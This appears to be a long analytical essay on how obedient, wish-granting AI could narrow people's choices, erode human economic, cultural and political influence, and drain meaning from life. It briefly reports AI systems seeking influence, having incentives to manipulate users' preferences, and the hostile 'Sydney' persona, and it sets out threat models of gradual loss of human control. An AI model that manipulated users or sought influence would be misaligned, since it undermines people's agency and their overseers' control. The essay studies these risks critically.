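An invented example shows how an adviser can narrow someone's choices without meaning to. A woman has lunch every day at one of two cafés. They are equally good, and a lunch at either is worth 1 to her. Her adviser doesn't know this and starts with an estimate, V, of 0 for both. After each lunch, it moves its estimate for that café a tenth of the way towards 1:

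V ← V + 0.1(1 − V)

The adviser picks the first café by tossing a coin, and after that always recommends the café with the higher estimate. After one lunch, the estimates are 0.1 for the café she tried and 0 for the other, so the adviser sends her back. The estimates are 0.19 and 0 after two lunches, and about 0.65 and 0 after ten. By then the adviser looks well informed, although it has learned nothing about the other café. All ten lunches were good, so she has no reason to complain. But if her usual café closes, she won't know that the one across the road is equally good, and the adviser's estimate for it will still be 0.

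Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations with a similar structure, using temporal-difference learning. In this method, a program repeatedly adjusts its estimates in light of new rewards, much as the café adviser does. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that pay off with different probabilities but are equally good in the long run. The values of the actions drift at random, to represent gradual changes in a person's life. An AI adviser works out which action is best and suggests it, and the suggestion slightly changes the action's value. The adviser knows the person's values and intentions perfectly and has no aims of its own, so it closely resembles a wish-granting AI.

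Within a single run of 10,000 steps, the person's choices narrowed to one of the four actions. In the run described in most detail, the AI's influence on the person's values was only one two-hundredth as strong as the random drift. The results were similar with an adviser that kept using its initial knowledge of the person's values, which other researchers had suggested as a safeguard against content feeds that polarise their users.

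Even a weak influence can matter if it is consistent, partly because random pushes tend to cancel out while pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose each random step moves a value up or down by 1. After 10,000 steps, the value will typically be about 100 away from where it started, since 100 is the square root of 10,000. A nudge of 1/200 per step, always in the same direction, will have added 50, which is half that distance even though the nudge is 200 times weaker than each random step. An adviser that always backs the current leader can also preserve a lead that arose by chance.

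The simulated person earned much more reward with the AI than without it. This supports the paper's main point, because anyone who looked only at reward would have called the AI a success and missed the disappearance of three of the four options. It also gives critics an argument, because the favoured action had become more valuable and choosing it every time was therefore sensible. If a council paves one of four equally good paths across a park, nearly everyone will use the paved one, but they can still walk on the others. To judge whether people have lost agency, we would need to know whether they could still choose the other options, which a record of their choices doesn't show.

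### Whether a better AI would avoid the problem

The café adviser made an elementary mistake by never trying the second café. A competent AI would explore, perhaps by sending the woman across the road one day in ten or by starting with high expectations. If both estimates had started at 2 instead of 0, each lunch would have been slightly disappointing, so the adviser would have alternated between the cafés, and after ten lunches both estimates would have been about 1.59. A wish-granting AI, which understands far more than this adviser, would presumably know from the start that the cafés were equally good.

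Exploration corrects an adviser's ignorance, but the adviser in the simulations of Mitelut and colleagues was not ignorant, and its help changed the values themselves. Suppose lunch at the first café is now worth 1.1 to the woman because the staff have got to know her. An adviser that sent her to the other café would learn that the first was better, and would be right to send her back. But it could not tell from her enjoyment alone that the first café was better because of its own earlier advice.

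There is some evidence of such a loop outside simulations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and so entrench them. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT models were released. This is consistent with a loop, though other things also change when a new model comes out. It is not yet known how far exploration would counteract the effect.

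A reader of the post that summarised the preprint objected that agency would need no separate treatment. Wanting to have several good options and to choose among them is a typical human value, the reader wrote, so an AI that learned human values would learn this one too. The post's author broadly agreed, but replied that agency must have priority and probably has to stay outside the ordinary optimisation, which would otherwise wear away other things, including truth and human values. He added that human values are flexible, and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink.

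The reader's objection is strong for an AI that acts on everything a person values, but weaker for one that grants wishes one at a time. When a man asks for a letter to his aunt, he assumes without saying so that it should not insult her. He rarely also assumes that he should stay able to write letters himself, because a single letter makes no noticeable difference to that ability. But if each wish reduced his remaining agency by a thousandth, he would have about 37 per cent left after a thousand wishes (0.999 to the power of 1,000), even if the benefit of each wish outweighed the loss when he made it.

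An AI could avoid this by considering the whole series of wishes, without a separate score for agency. But Carroll and colleagues found that when an AI maximises a person's satisfaction as she feels it at each moment, planning far enough ahead gives it an incentive to influence her under fairly weak conditions, and planning less far ahead can create other such incentives. An AI that simply told the man where his wishes were leading would avoid those incentives and let him decide whether he minded.

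Another reader thought that cities, capitalism, religion, mass media and elections also deplete agency. The comment was friendly, but it suggests a difficulty for the authors. If everything around us shapes what we want, it isn't obvious why an AI's influence should be worse than a newspaper's. Their best answer is probably that an AI can predict and respond to one person all day, which no newspaper could do. That makes a stronger effect plausible, but we would need evidence about real people to know how strong it would be.

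The simulations provide little of that evidence, and the summary post itself calls them "relatively trivial". The simulated person has only four options and no friends, and she never gets bored. She also cannot notice that her life has become narrow and ask for something different, as real people do, though not always in time. The simulations show that an AI with perfect knowledge and no bad intentions could narrow someone's choices, but not how likely this is.

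More varied simulations have since found that helping one person can reduce another's agency. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generated many small grid-like worlds in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander is present. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost agency in 27 to 96 per cent of these worlds, and the assistant's goal and capability strongly affected the result. These worlds are simple too, but they complicate the idea that help weakens the person who receives it. The loss arose when the assistant kept choosing actions that gave its user more power and the bystander less, so an AI that protected only its own user's agency would have had no reason to stop.

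## The view that institutions stop serving people they do not need

A person can keep all her skills and still lose influence, because influence also depends on what others need from her. A baker has nothing to bargain with if her customers can all wish for bread. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, argues that whole populations could lose influence over companies, culture and government in the same way. Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud wrote the paper, and its announcement led Barnett to defend a peaceful loss of human influence.

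They begin by asking why companies and governments now serve ordinary people as well as they do. Their scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do, or AI systems conspiring with each other.

### The six claims

The argument runs in six steps:

1. Large systems such as governments and economies shape our future, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
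2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought in order to work at all.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
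5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, which is explicit alignment, and partly because institutions rely on people, which is implicit alignment. A town hospital has both. Residents elect the council that funds it, and they complain when waiting lists grow. The hospital also needs nurses, who leave if the wards are filthy, and doctors, who quietly ignore stupid rules. The local factory needs healthy workers, so it lobbies for a new wing. Nobody planned the protection that comes from this reliance, and Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate it "because we have never seen its absence".

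Proponents of this view claim only that today's institutions satisfy people to some degree, not that they are just. The third claim needs the most defending. It is easy to see why implicit alignment would fade if AI did the nursing, but less clear why residents would lose their votes or their power to complain. The reason differs between the economy, culture and the state.

### The economy

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to mean that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Someone can buy coffee because she earns a wage, and her money gives farmers, shippers and baristas a reason to supply it. If AI did the work, she would lose her wage, and companies would have less reason to provide the coffee she wants.

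Pensions, benefits and investment income already pay for much consumer spending, so people could keep buying goods without wages as long as they owned assets or someone paid them. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but such people would depend on property law or a government's goodwill rather than on being useful, as workers do.

People would also lose most of their deliberate means of steering the economy. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. A company that makes something harmful may struggle to recruit today, but it could use AI instead of persuading people to work there. Boycotts would still be possible, though they would hurt less as consumers' share of spending fell.

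Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. Training a surgeon takes years, while a second copy of an AI needs only the computing power to run it. Firms that employ people must pay minimum wages, follow safety rules and make social security payments, and few equivalents apply to AI. Expectations matter too, because a student who thinks AI will soon translate everything won't spend five years learning Japanese, so there will be fewer translators and employers will need AI even more.

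The change might begin before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first lose out to other people working with AI assistants. If those teams are faster but their output reflects their members' values less faithfully, a growing share of important work will express values that nobody quite holds.

Wages might give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified graph, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

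A small town's building trade can show why. Building a house takes ten different tasks, each of which takes one worker one day. The town has 100 workers, so it finishes 10 houses a day, and each worker can earn at most a tenth of a house a day. Then the town gets machines that can do 300 tasks a day, but only certain kinds. Once the machines can do seven of the ten kinds, workers do only three tasks per house, and the town finishes about 33 houses a day. Because the machines have spare capacity and workers are scarce, builders compete for workers, whose pay can rise to a third of a house a day.

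Next the machines learn an eighth task. They can now manage only 37.5 houses a day, because they do eight tasks on each. Those houses need only 75 workers. The other 25 people offer to work for less, and everyone's pay falls towards the least that anybody will accept. This happens even though two of the ten tasks still need a human and the town is building more houses than ever. With more machines, workers would stay scarce for longer, so the timing of the collapse in pay depends on how fast machine capacity grows compared with the range of tasks that machines can do.

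A voter in that town who looked at her payslip after the seventh task would have had no reason to worry.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, customs, values, art and media, which they treat as competing to spread, much as organisms do. Until now, every belief has needed people to carry it, so a belief that badly damages the community holding it tends to disappear along with that community. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. This limit on harmful beliefs is loose, since destructive ideologies have killed millions of people, but even those needed enough living followers to survive.

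If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed books, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people. With a wish-granting AI, somebody would still have to ask for this. But one believer could ask for a million pamphlets, each written to suit its reader, where a movement once needed thousands of willing preachers.

Societies have slowly learned to be wary of spam and addictive games, but AI may produce new kinds of persuasion faster than people can learn to recognise them. Opting out would also become harder. Once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, a person who refuses to use it may have little to talk about with her friends.

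The paper's early example is a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small. The case is also weak evidence that ideas can already spread without people, because it depended on people at every step. Users found Sydney fascinating and passed the conversations on.

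*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas because people would not notice the loss. Someone who loses a job knows it, but someone whose tastes and values have changed sees only that he now wants different things, and has no reason to protest. Sahoo therefore wants rules in place before the change begins. The problem is real, and resembles the one Elster described with the fox and the grapes, but Sahoo overstates it by calling cultural disempowerment unrecognisable. Parents who worry about what phones are doing to their children have noticed a cultural change while living through it, though they have found it much harder to do anything about it.

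### The state

Governments have needed their people for money, labour and fighting. Kulveit and colleagues follow the political scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wants engineers has to build schools, and one that wants willing soldiers may have to give them the vote. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes need their people less and can be less responsive to them, though the record of such states is mixed.

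The need for soldiers and police also protects people. Even a dictator cannot push his security forces too far, or hurt too many of the families they come from, because they might overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does. An individual soldier can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with an AI that always obeys would remove that protection, so in this respect better alignment makes the problem worse.

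Officials and judges matter for similar reasons. A clerk can use her judgement when a rule would produce a cruel result, and a citizen can argue with her. If AI drafts and applies the laws, the law may become so complicated that a citizen needs another AI to tell her what it is. Elections could continue. Ministers would still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what existing law says.

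This could happen even if no government wanted it. A country that kept people in its army and ministries for their own sake might fall behind a rival that did not, and its leaders would know that.

Supporters of the theory disagree about which form of dependence matters most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that taxes are crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or to stay away from work. The difference affects how much warning people would have. If taxes matter most, a government might start to neglect its citizens as soon as most of its revenue came from AI companies. But if force matters most, citizens would keep some influence over the government until machines could do the work of the police and the army.

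### How one loss leads to another

People usually expect these systems to keep each other in check. For example, if companies stop paying wages, voters can tell the government to tax them and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

Those who have power in one area can use it to gain power in another, for good or ill. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence politicians and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise fund campaigns against any law that would stop them, and each success would leave them with more money for the next campaign.

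A remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government pays everyone a generous income from taxes on AI, people depend on the government instead of employers, at a time when the government depends less on them economically. More democracy does not solve everything either, because a government that follows public opinion closely is more exposed to AI's influence if AI is shaping that opinion.

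The last reason is that the same temptations appear everywhere at once. Companies want cheaper work, states want an edge over their rivals, and lonely people want company.

The argument about tobacco is weaker than it looks, because if systems can influence each other for good or ill, a healthy system can also repair a damaged one, and governments did eventually restrict smoking. So the theory depends mainly on the claim that the same pressures would weaken all three systems together, leaving none healthy enough to repair the others. That claim is plausible for very capable AI, because a machine that can replace an accountant can probably replace a tax inspector too, but it is less plausible for the next few years, when AI might replace many accountants while armies and police forces still consist of people.

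### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how both relative disempowerment, the comfortable kind that doesn't alarm Barnett, and absolute disempowerment might come about.

Relative disempowerment might feel like success. The economy could grow, crime could fall, public services could improve, and most people could live well from investments or government payments. Culture could flourish too. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. They still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to ends it chooses. Barnett would disagree, and economic facts could not settle the dispute.

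Absolute disempowerment would happen mainly through prices. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make food and housing expensive even while films and conversation cost almost nothing. Suppliers might also stop making things for people once people were a tiny part of the market.

In a world of wish-granting AI, it is less clear who would outbid people for land, since an AI with no aims of its own would not want any. The bids would have to come from a person with vast ambitions, or from a company carrying out an old instruction to grow. The slide from relative to absolute disempowerment is therefore less certain than in a world where AIs pursue their own goals, and it depends more on what a few rich owners want.

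### Why obedience does not prevent it

The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than the 2025 paper. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described one in two parts, rejecting the usual picture of a malicious machine that suddenly seizes power. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, while the things they care about but can't measure fall behind. A police force might reduce reported crimes, for example, without making anyone safer. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* explains that this scenario assumes the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much wider for machine learning than for people and their institutions. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, and society eventually breaks down.

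Christiano was describing what might happen if people failed to achieve intent alignment. A wish-granting AI would avoid both parts of that failure, because it would understand that the police chief wants less crime rather than fewer reports, and it would not seek influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different failure, in which people can gradually lose influence "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

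For example, a woman who owns a haulage firm might ask her wish-granting AI to plan the routes, which it does well. She still approves each contract herself, which takes an hour. A rival lets his AI approve contracts, so he can answer customers in a second. After losing three customers, she asks her AI to approve contracts too. Later she asks it to choose the suppliers, set the prices and decide when to buy lorries, each time because someone else has already done so. The AI does exactly what she meant each time, but after five years no one at either firm makes any important decisions.

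An example with invented profits shows why two competing owners would both hand their firms' decisions to AI. If people make the decisions at both firms, each earns 10. If only one firm hands over its decisions, it becomes faster and earns 14, while the other earns 3. If both hand them over, neither has an advantage and each earns 10 again. Each owner therefore earns more by handing over, whatever the other does: 14 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 10 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't. So both hand over, and they end up with the same profits as before and no say in their own businesses.

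A more obedient or more honest AI would not change these numbers. If the owner asked an honest AI for advice, it would have to tell her that she earns more by handing over. The villagers could have kept their shop by continuing to pay a little extra, but a haulier who keeps earning 3 may go bankrupt, leaving only the firms that handed over. The owners could escape only by making an agreement that both would keep, perhaps with their AIs negotiating and enforcing it.

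Mowshowitz describes the same problem in two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they enter Phase 2, in which AI is better than people at essentially everything and people somehow have to keep control of the future. He argues that they could fail even if the AIs are aligned, understand and follow instructions, and never revolt or collude. They could fail even if everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user, which is almost exactly what Zuckerberg promises, because every person, company and government would still have to put the AI in charge or lose to those who did. He thinks people would be unlikely to survive this for many years.

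The economist Tyler Cowen was not convinced. According to Mowshowitz, he asked when humans had ever been in control and argued, much as Barnett did, that individuals are helpless against a united society but rarely have to face one. He also thought AIs were unlikely to collude. Mowshowitz answers that the theory doesn't require them to. He argues that nobody was in control before, but the results suited people fairly well because everyone who made decisions was human and wanted roughly human things, and that competition among AIs wouldn't have that effect.

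Mowshowitz also thinks Cowen wrongly assumes people will keep controlling the AIs they own. He expects owners to give an AI a goal and let it act on its own, because an AI that has to wait for approval will lose to one that doesn't. A wish-granting AI could end up acting this way too, since its owner could wish for it to make as much money as possible without checking in.

But the haulier could withdraw that wish at any time, and until she does, she can spend the profits as she likes. This is a gap in the argument as it applies to obedient AI. Machines with no aims of their own still follow somebody's wishes, and in a competitive economy those will be the wishes of whoever owns the successful firms. Ordinary people could lose nearly all their influence while a few owners gained a great deal.

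### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies in California offer free meals and do their employees' laundry because they need skilled staff whom competitors would gladly hire. Once AI can do the work, employers have no reason to provide these benefits, and the state has no financial reason to educate people.

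The name "intelligence curse" refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens than one would expect. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse. An oil state still needs some workers, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI will not run out, and it could replace the workers, officials and soldiers.

*The Intelligence Curse* also replies to the common objection that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. It accepts that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but argues that they would have no wages to pay her with, and that the government would gain nothing from educating their children. Production could continue without ordinary customers, because states want territory and rich people may want to colonise Mars.

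Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of the mostly rich OECD countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. When other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, they write, the curse is taking hold. The obvious weakness of this warning sign is that Norway treats its citizens very well, as Drago and Laine emphasise. Sources of revenue show how much a government needs its people's taxes, but that need is only part of what decides how it treats them.

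Pensions are a similar reason for doubt. Many governments spend heavily on retired people, who vote but no longer work. This suggests that explicit alignment, through means such as voting, can survive for a while without the implicit alignment that comes from needing people's work. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, who support pensions because they expect to retire too. If nobody worked, pensions would need another source of support.

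The two theories differ mainly over who gains the influence that most people lose. Drago and Laine expect it to go to powerful people, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that danger but warn that the powerful might also lose control as their own organisations hand decisions to AI. The intelligence curse fits a wish-granting AI better, since such an AI leaves its owner in charge. Agreement between the theories shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Drago and Laine thank Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others, for reviewing drafts. As a practical response, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

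### Whether people would fight back

In all these accounts, people lose their influence without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this their biggest flaw. He criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In his view, both describe feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process.

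He describes several ways in which people could change the course of events. They act on what they believe is happening. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make its customers withdraw their money, causing it to fail. People also organise to protect their work. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be lawyers and programmers, who could be better at organising than weavers were.

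Jedlička also expects countries to go different ways. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both its companies and its public debate. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. He imagines that people could also gradually split into hostile political camps over AI. Some would love their AI companions and defend them, while others would feel that AI was restricting their freedom and turn against it.

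Jedlička himself proposes a "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances beyond human control. Jedlička expects a social upheaval before then, because people who expect that point to arrive will act to stop it, hasten it or prepare for it. A prediction of disempowerment might then turn out false because it alarmed enough people into acting.

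Part of this criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss whether people would notice and resist, explain why they think protest would become less effective, and say that intervention is still possible. They also propose remedies, though they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. On differences between countries, they reply that if some hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have lost the most influence. But Jedlička is right that they never work out when resistance would succeed, which a theory that predicts an "effectively irreversible" loss needs to do.

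*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same demand more precisely. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule it, an alternative to it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show how each of these would disappear.

In his AXRP interview, Christiano argued that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them if they tried to undo the change. Wish-granting AIs would not themselves want to stop anyone, but their owners might order them to.

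A defender of the view can fairly reply that strikes and revolts have worked when the people in power needed the strikers, or when soldiers refused to put the rebels down, and that AI would weaken both kinds of pressure. The machine-breakers are a poor example of successful resistance, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. He also concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the people it was aimed at, that a very advanced AI might foresee unrest, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt broke out.

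With those concessions, the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Resistance has a good chance while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers, so it matters whether people become alarmed before that need ends or only afterwards. Jedlička can cite the protests and strikes that have already begun as evidence of early alarm. The defender can reply that the builders' pay in the small town peaked just before it collapsed.

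Jedlička's argument is strongest where people lose their jobs and have somebody to blame, and weaker where they grow richer as they lose influence. The weavers of 1811 knew which machines had cut their wages, but the haulier who handed over her contracts, prices and lorries had asked for every change herself, so any protest would be against her own instructions.

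## The question of meaning when nothing needs to be done

Even if people living with a wish-granting AI kept their skills, money and votes, anyone who baked bread, mended bicycles or studied medicine would know that a wish could supply better bread, bicycles and doctors. Long before today's AI systems, philosophers were arguing about whether a life can have a point when every result is available on request.

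The dispute over whether life would still have "a point" is about whether the feeling that life is worthwhile would be justified. The feeling alone isn't enough, since an AI that can do anything possible could presumably produce it with a harmless drug.

### Nozick's machines

In "The Experience Machine," a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give a person any experience she wanted. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to spend their lives in the tank, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things as well as experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality that people did not design.

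A wish-granting AI changes the real world, so it avoids most of the objections to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user only simulated experiences. If a woman wishes for a novel, a real novel appears and her friends can read it. But if she wanted to write one herself, the AI has not given her what she wanted. Nozick raised this problem by imagining a "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". In 1989 he wrote that people want to explore reality and change it themselves.

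He didn't explain how much a person must do for a change to be her own. An architect lays no bricks, yet we call the bridge hers because her decisions explain its shape and strength. Someone who wishes for "a beautiful bridge" decides almost nothing. She would contribute more if she rejected forty designs and said what was wrong with each. The design blog Big Medium observes that a genie works out how to get something and leaves its owner to decide what she wants, which most people are bad at. Making good wishes might therefore become a skill worth being proud of. But a genie that understood her perfectly could start with the design she would eventually accept, unless her taste formed only as she rejected the others.

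The experience machine is weaker evidence against a genie than it may appear. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* describes a reversed version from the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi, in which a reliable source tells you you are already in the machine and offers you a chance to leave for an unknown reality. Studies show most people would stay. So some of the reluctance to plug in may be a preference for the life one already has. People who had grown up with genies might be just as reluctant to give them up to make their bread matter again.

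Nozick also stipulated that nobody would have to stay out of the tank to help others, because everyone could have a machine. People who refuse to plug in on those terms must have some other reason, so their refusal can't show that they want to be needed.

Kraut (2024), in a manuscript for the Tanner Lectures, questions whether accomplishment and love have value apart from experience. He thinks the sense of accomplishment and the feeling of loving and being loved are what make a life go well, and a sleeping person has at best a small share of these. On this view, a genie does no harm as long as people keep the sense of accomplishment. But that sense normally depends on believing that one has accomplished something, and a woman who wished for her novel knows she didn't write it.

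### Effort and the difference it makes

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI creates "achievement gaps" at work, where something good happens but nobody deserves much credit. They treat these as the reverse of responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. A radiologist who spends her days confirming an AI's correct diagnoses might face an achievement gap, because she has done little to help her patients recover.

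Such gaps don't have to mean fewer achievements overall. A man who could never have paid a film crew might make a good film with AI. A wish-granting AI is a harder case because it could make a better film entirely without him.

How much meaning survives depends on what counts as an achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines it as a difficult process that competently brings about a product. By that standard, the man who grew vegetables for his family can still take credit for the vegetables after the AI arrives, but not for keeping his family fed, since the AI could do that anyway.

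A surgeon makes a difference to somebody even if a colleague would probably have operated in her place, because the colleague would have had to neglect another patient or give up his evening. A person who does a job that a wish-granting AI could have done doesn't free it to help anyone else, because the AI never runs short of time. This difference answers an optimist who might say that few people pass such a strict test today, and that we still credit the surgeon with saving her patient.

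### A life spent playing games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games could fill a life in which nobody had to work. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue featuring the insect from Aesop's fable that sang all summer and starved in winter. *Homo Ludens*, a review of the book by Kontos (1981), gives its definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole, but the rules forbid the efficient method of carrying it there. She accepts the rules because without them there would be no golf. Suits called this acceptance the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for game. In a passage reproduced by The Marginalian (2026), he remarks that adding needless obstacles to a task would seem irrational anywhere except in a game.

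Suits then describes a utopia much like a world of wish-granting AI. Machines do all the necessary work, and people have solved every problem they had with one another. An obedient AI couldn't achieve the second part, because people's wishes conflict. One inhabitant gets bored after ten years of travel and sunbathing and takes up carpentry. Nobody needs his houses, because the machines supply houses instantly, so he builds for the sake of building. Suits concludes that the carpenter is playing a game, as a golfer is. A scientist who works on a problem without looking up the answer in the computers is like someone doing a crossword the day before the newspaper prints the solution. Friendship and art, which had seemed to disappear along with scarcity, come back once people are striving, winning and losing again.

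Mitchell complains that scholars of games quote Suits's definition and ignore the rest of the book, which ends with Suits letting his own utopia fail. A disciple, Skepticus, objects that not everyone likes games. The Grasshopper then has a vision in which people decide that lives made up only of games are scarcely worth living, and this eventually brings down the automated paradise. He concludes that most people have to believe they are doing something useful. Kontos makes a different criticism, that freely choosing an activity is not enough to make it meaningful.

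John Danaher is more hopeful in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He compares a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to remain useful, with a "virtual utopia", in which they devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, and he prefers the virtual one. A chess club would count as virtual in this sense, even without computers. Its members could become skilful, generous and fond of one another although nobody's livelihood depended on the result.

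Danaher and the Grasshopper in his final vision disagree partly about psychology, so evidence could help settle their disagreement. Studies of people who lose their jobs or win lotteries provide only indirect evidence, because those people still live in a society that needs other people's work.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. A reviewer quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias points out that Bostrom assumes an AI that "does exactly what we ask it to do", which is very nearly an AI that grants every wish.

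In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports that Bostrom considers the end of paid work, or "shallow redundancy", a fairly superficial problem. Schools and customs could prepare people to enjoy sport, conversation, nature and the arts. Deep redundancy is harder to deal with because people also lose the practical reasons for their leisure activities. For example, a man who runs to keep fit could have tiny machines condition his body while he sleeps, and a woman learning Portuguese could have an AI edit the language into her brain.

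The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against the thought that such lives would be futile. In *Deep Utopia* they are:

- pleasure, which technology could make far more intense and lasting
- the texture of experience, meaning what a person takes pleasure in, such as beauty or a deep truth
- activities that people do for their own sake
- artificial purpose, meaning goals that people set for themselves or each other, such as climbing Everest
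- purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions, such as making a gift by hand for someone you love

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* presents Bostrom's proposals as answers to increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to drugged bliss can spend her days on great art. If she also wants drama and the chance of failure, she can take up a sport. She is much harder to satisfy if she insists on making a difference to the world.

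The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must involve producing something of value, and Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this test. Bostrom replies that a person could still love and appreciate the good things around her, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom offers a plausible theory of meaning but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals, or show how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure.

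One reason to doubt Bostrom's answer is that loving people usually includes being ready to help them. A lifeguard who never has to leave her chair is still useful, because a swimmer might get into trouble. If a genie were also watching the beach, her readiness would still reflect well on her character, but it would make nobody safer.

### Climbing the mountain

A woman who has trained for three years to climb a difficult mountain can still have the pleasure of the climb, the skill she has built up and the company of her climbing partner, even if her AI could put her on the summit in a moment. Suits used the example of Edmund Hillary, who would have refused a helicopter because he wanted to climb Everest, not merely to be at the top.

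A player's obstacle still counts under Suits's definition of a game, even though a single wish to the AI would remove it. The definition requires an easier way that the player declines to use, so the AI only makes it clearer that she is playing a game.

Yudkowsky doubts that doing something the hard way would feel the same if an easy way were always available. In his essays on "fun theory", he asks what would make life enjoyable once technology had solved our problems. In one of them, *Harmful Options* (2008), he imagines a computer game with a side corridor, always visible out of the corner of the player's eye, that bypasses every enemy and still gives the player all the rewards. He suspects that the corridor would make the game less fun even for someone who never used it. He also imagines a Devil who makes a man miserable just by offering to grant wishes, without ever granting one.

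Later studies have cast doubt on the experiments behind his argument. He began from research suggesting that more choice can make people less happy, but a reader linked to later work that found no significant effect. He also recalled an experiment in which people who had resisted a cookie did worse on mental tests. When Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the theory behind this experiment in 23 laboratories in 2016, using a different task, they found an effect close to zero.

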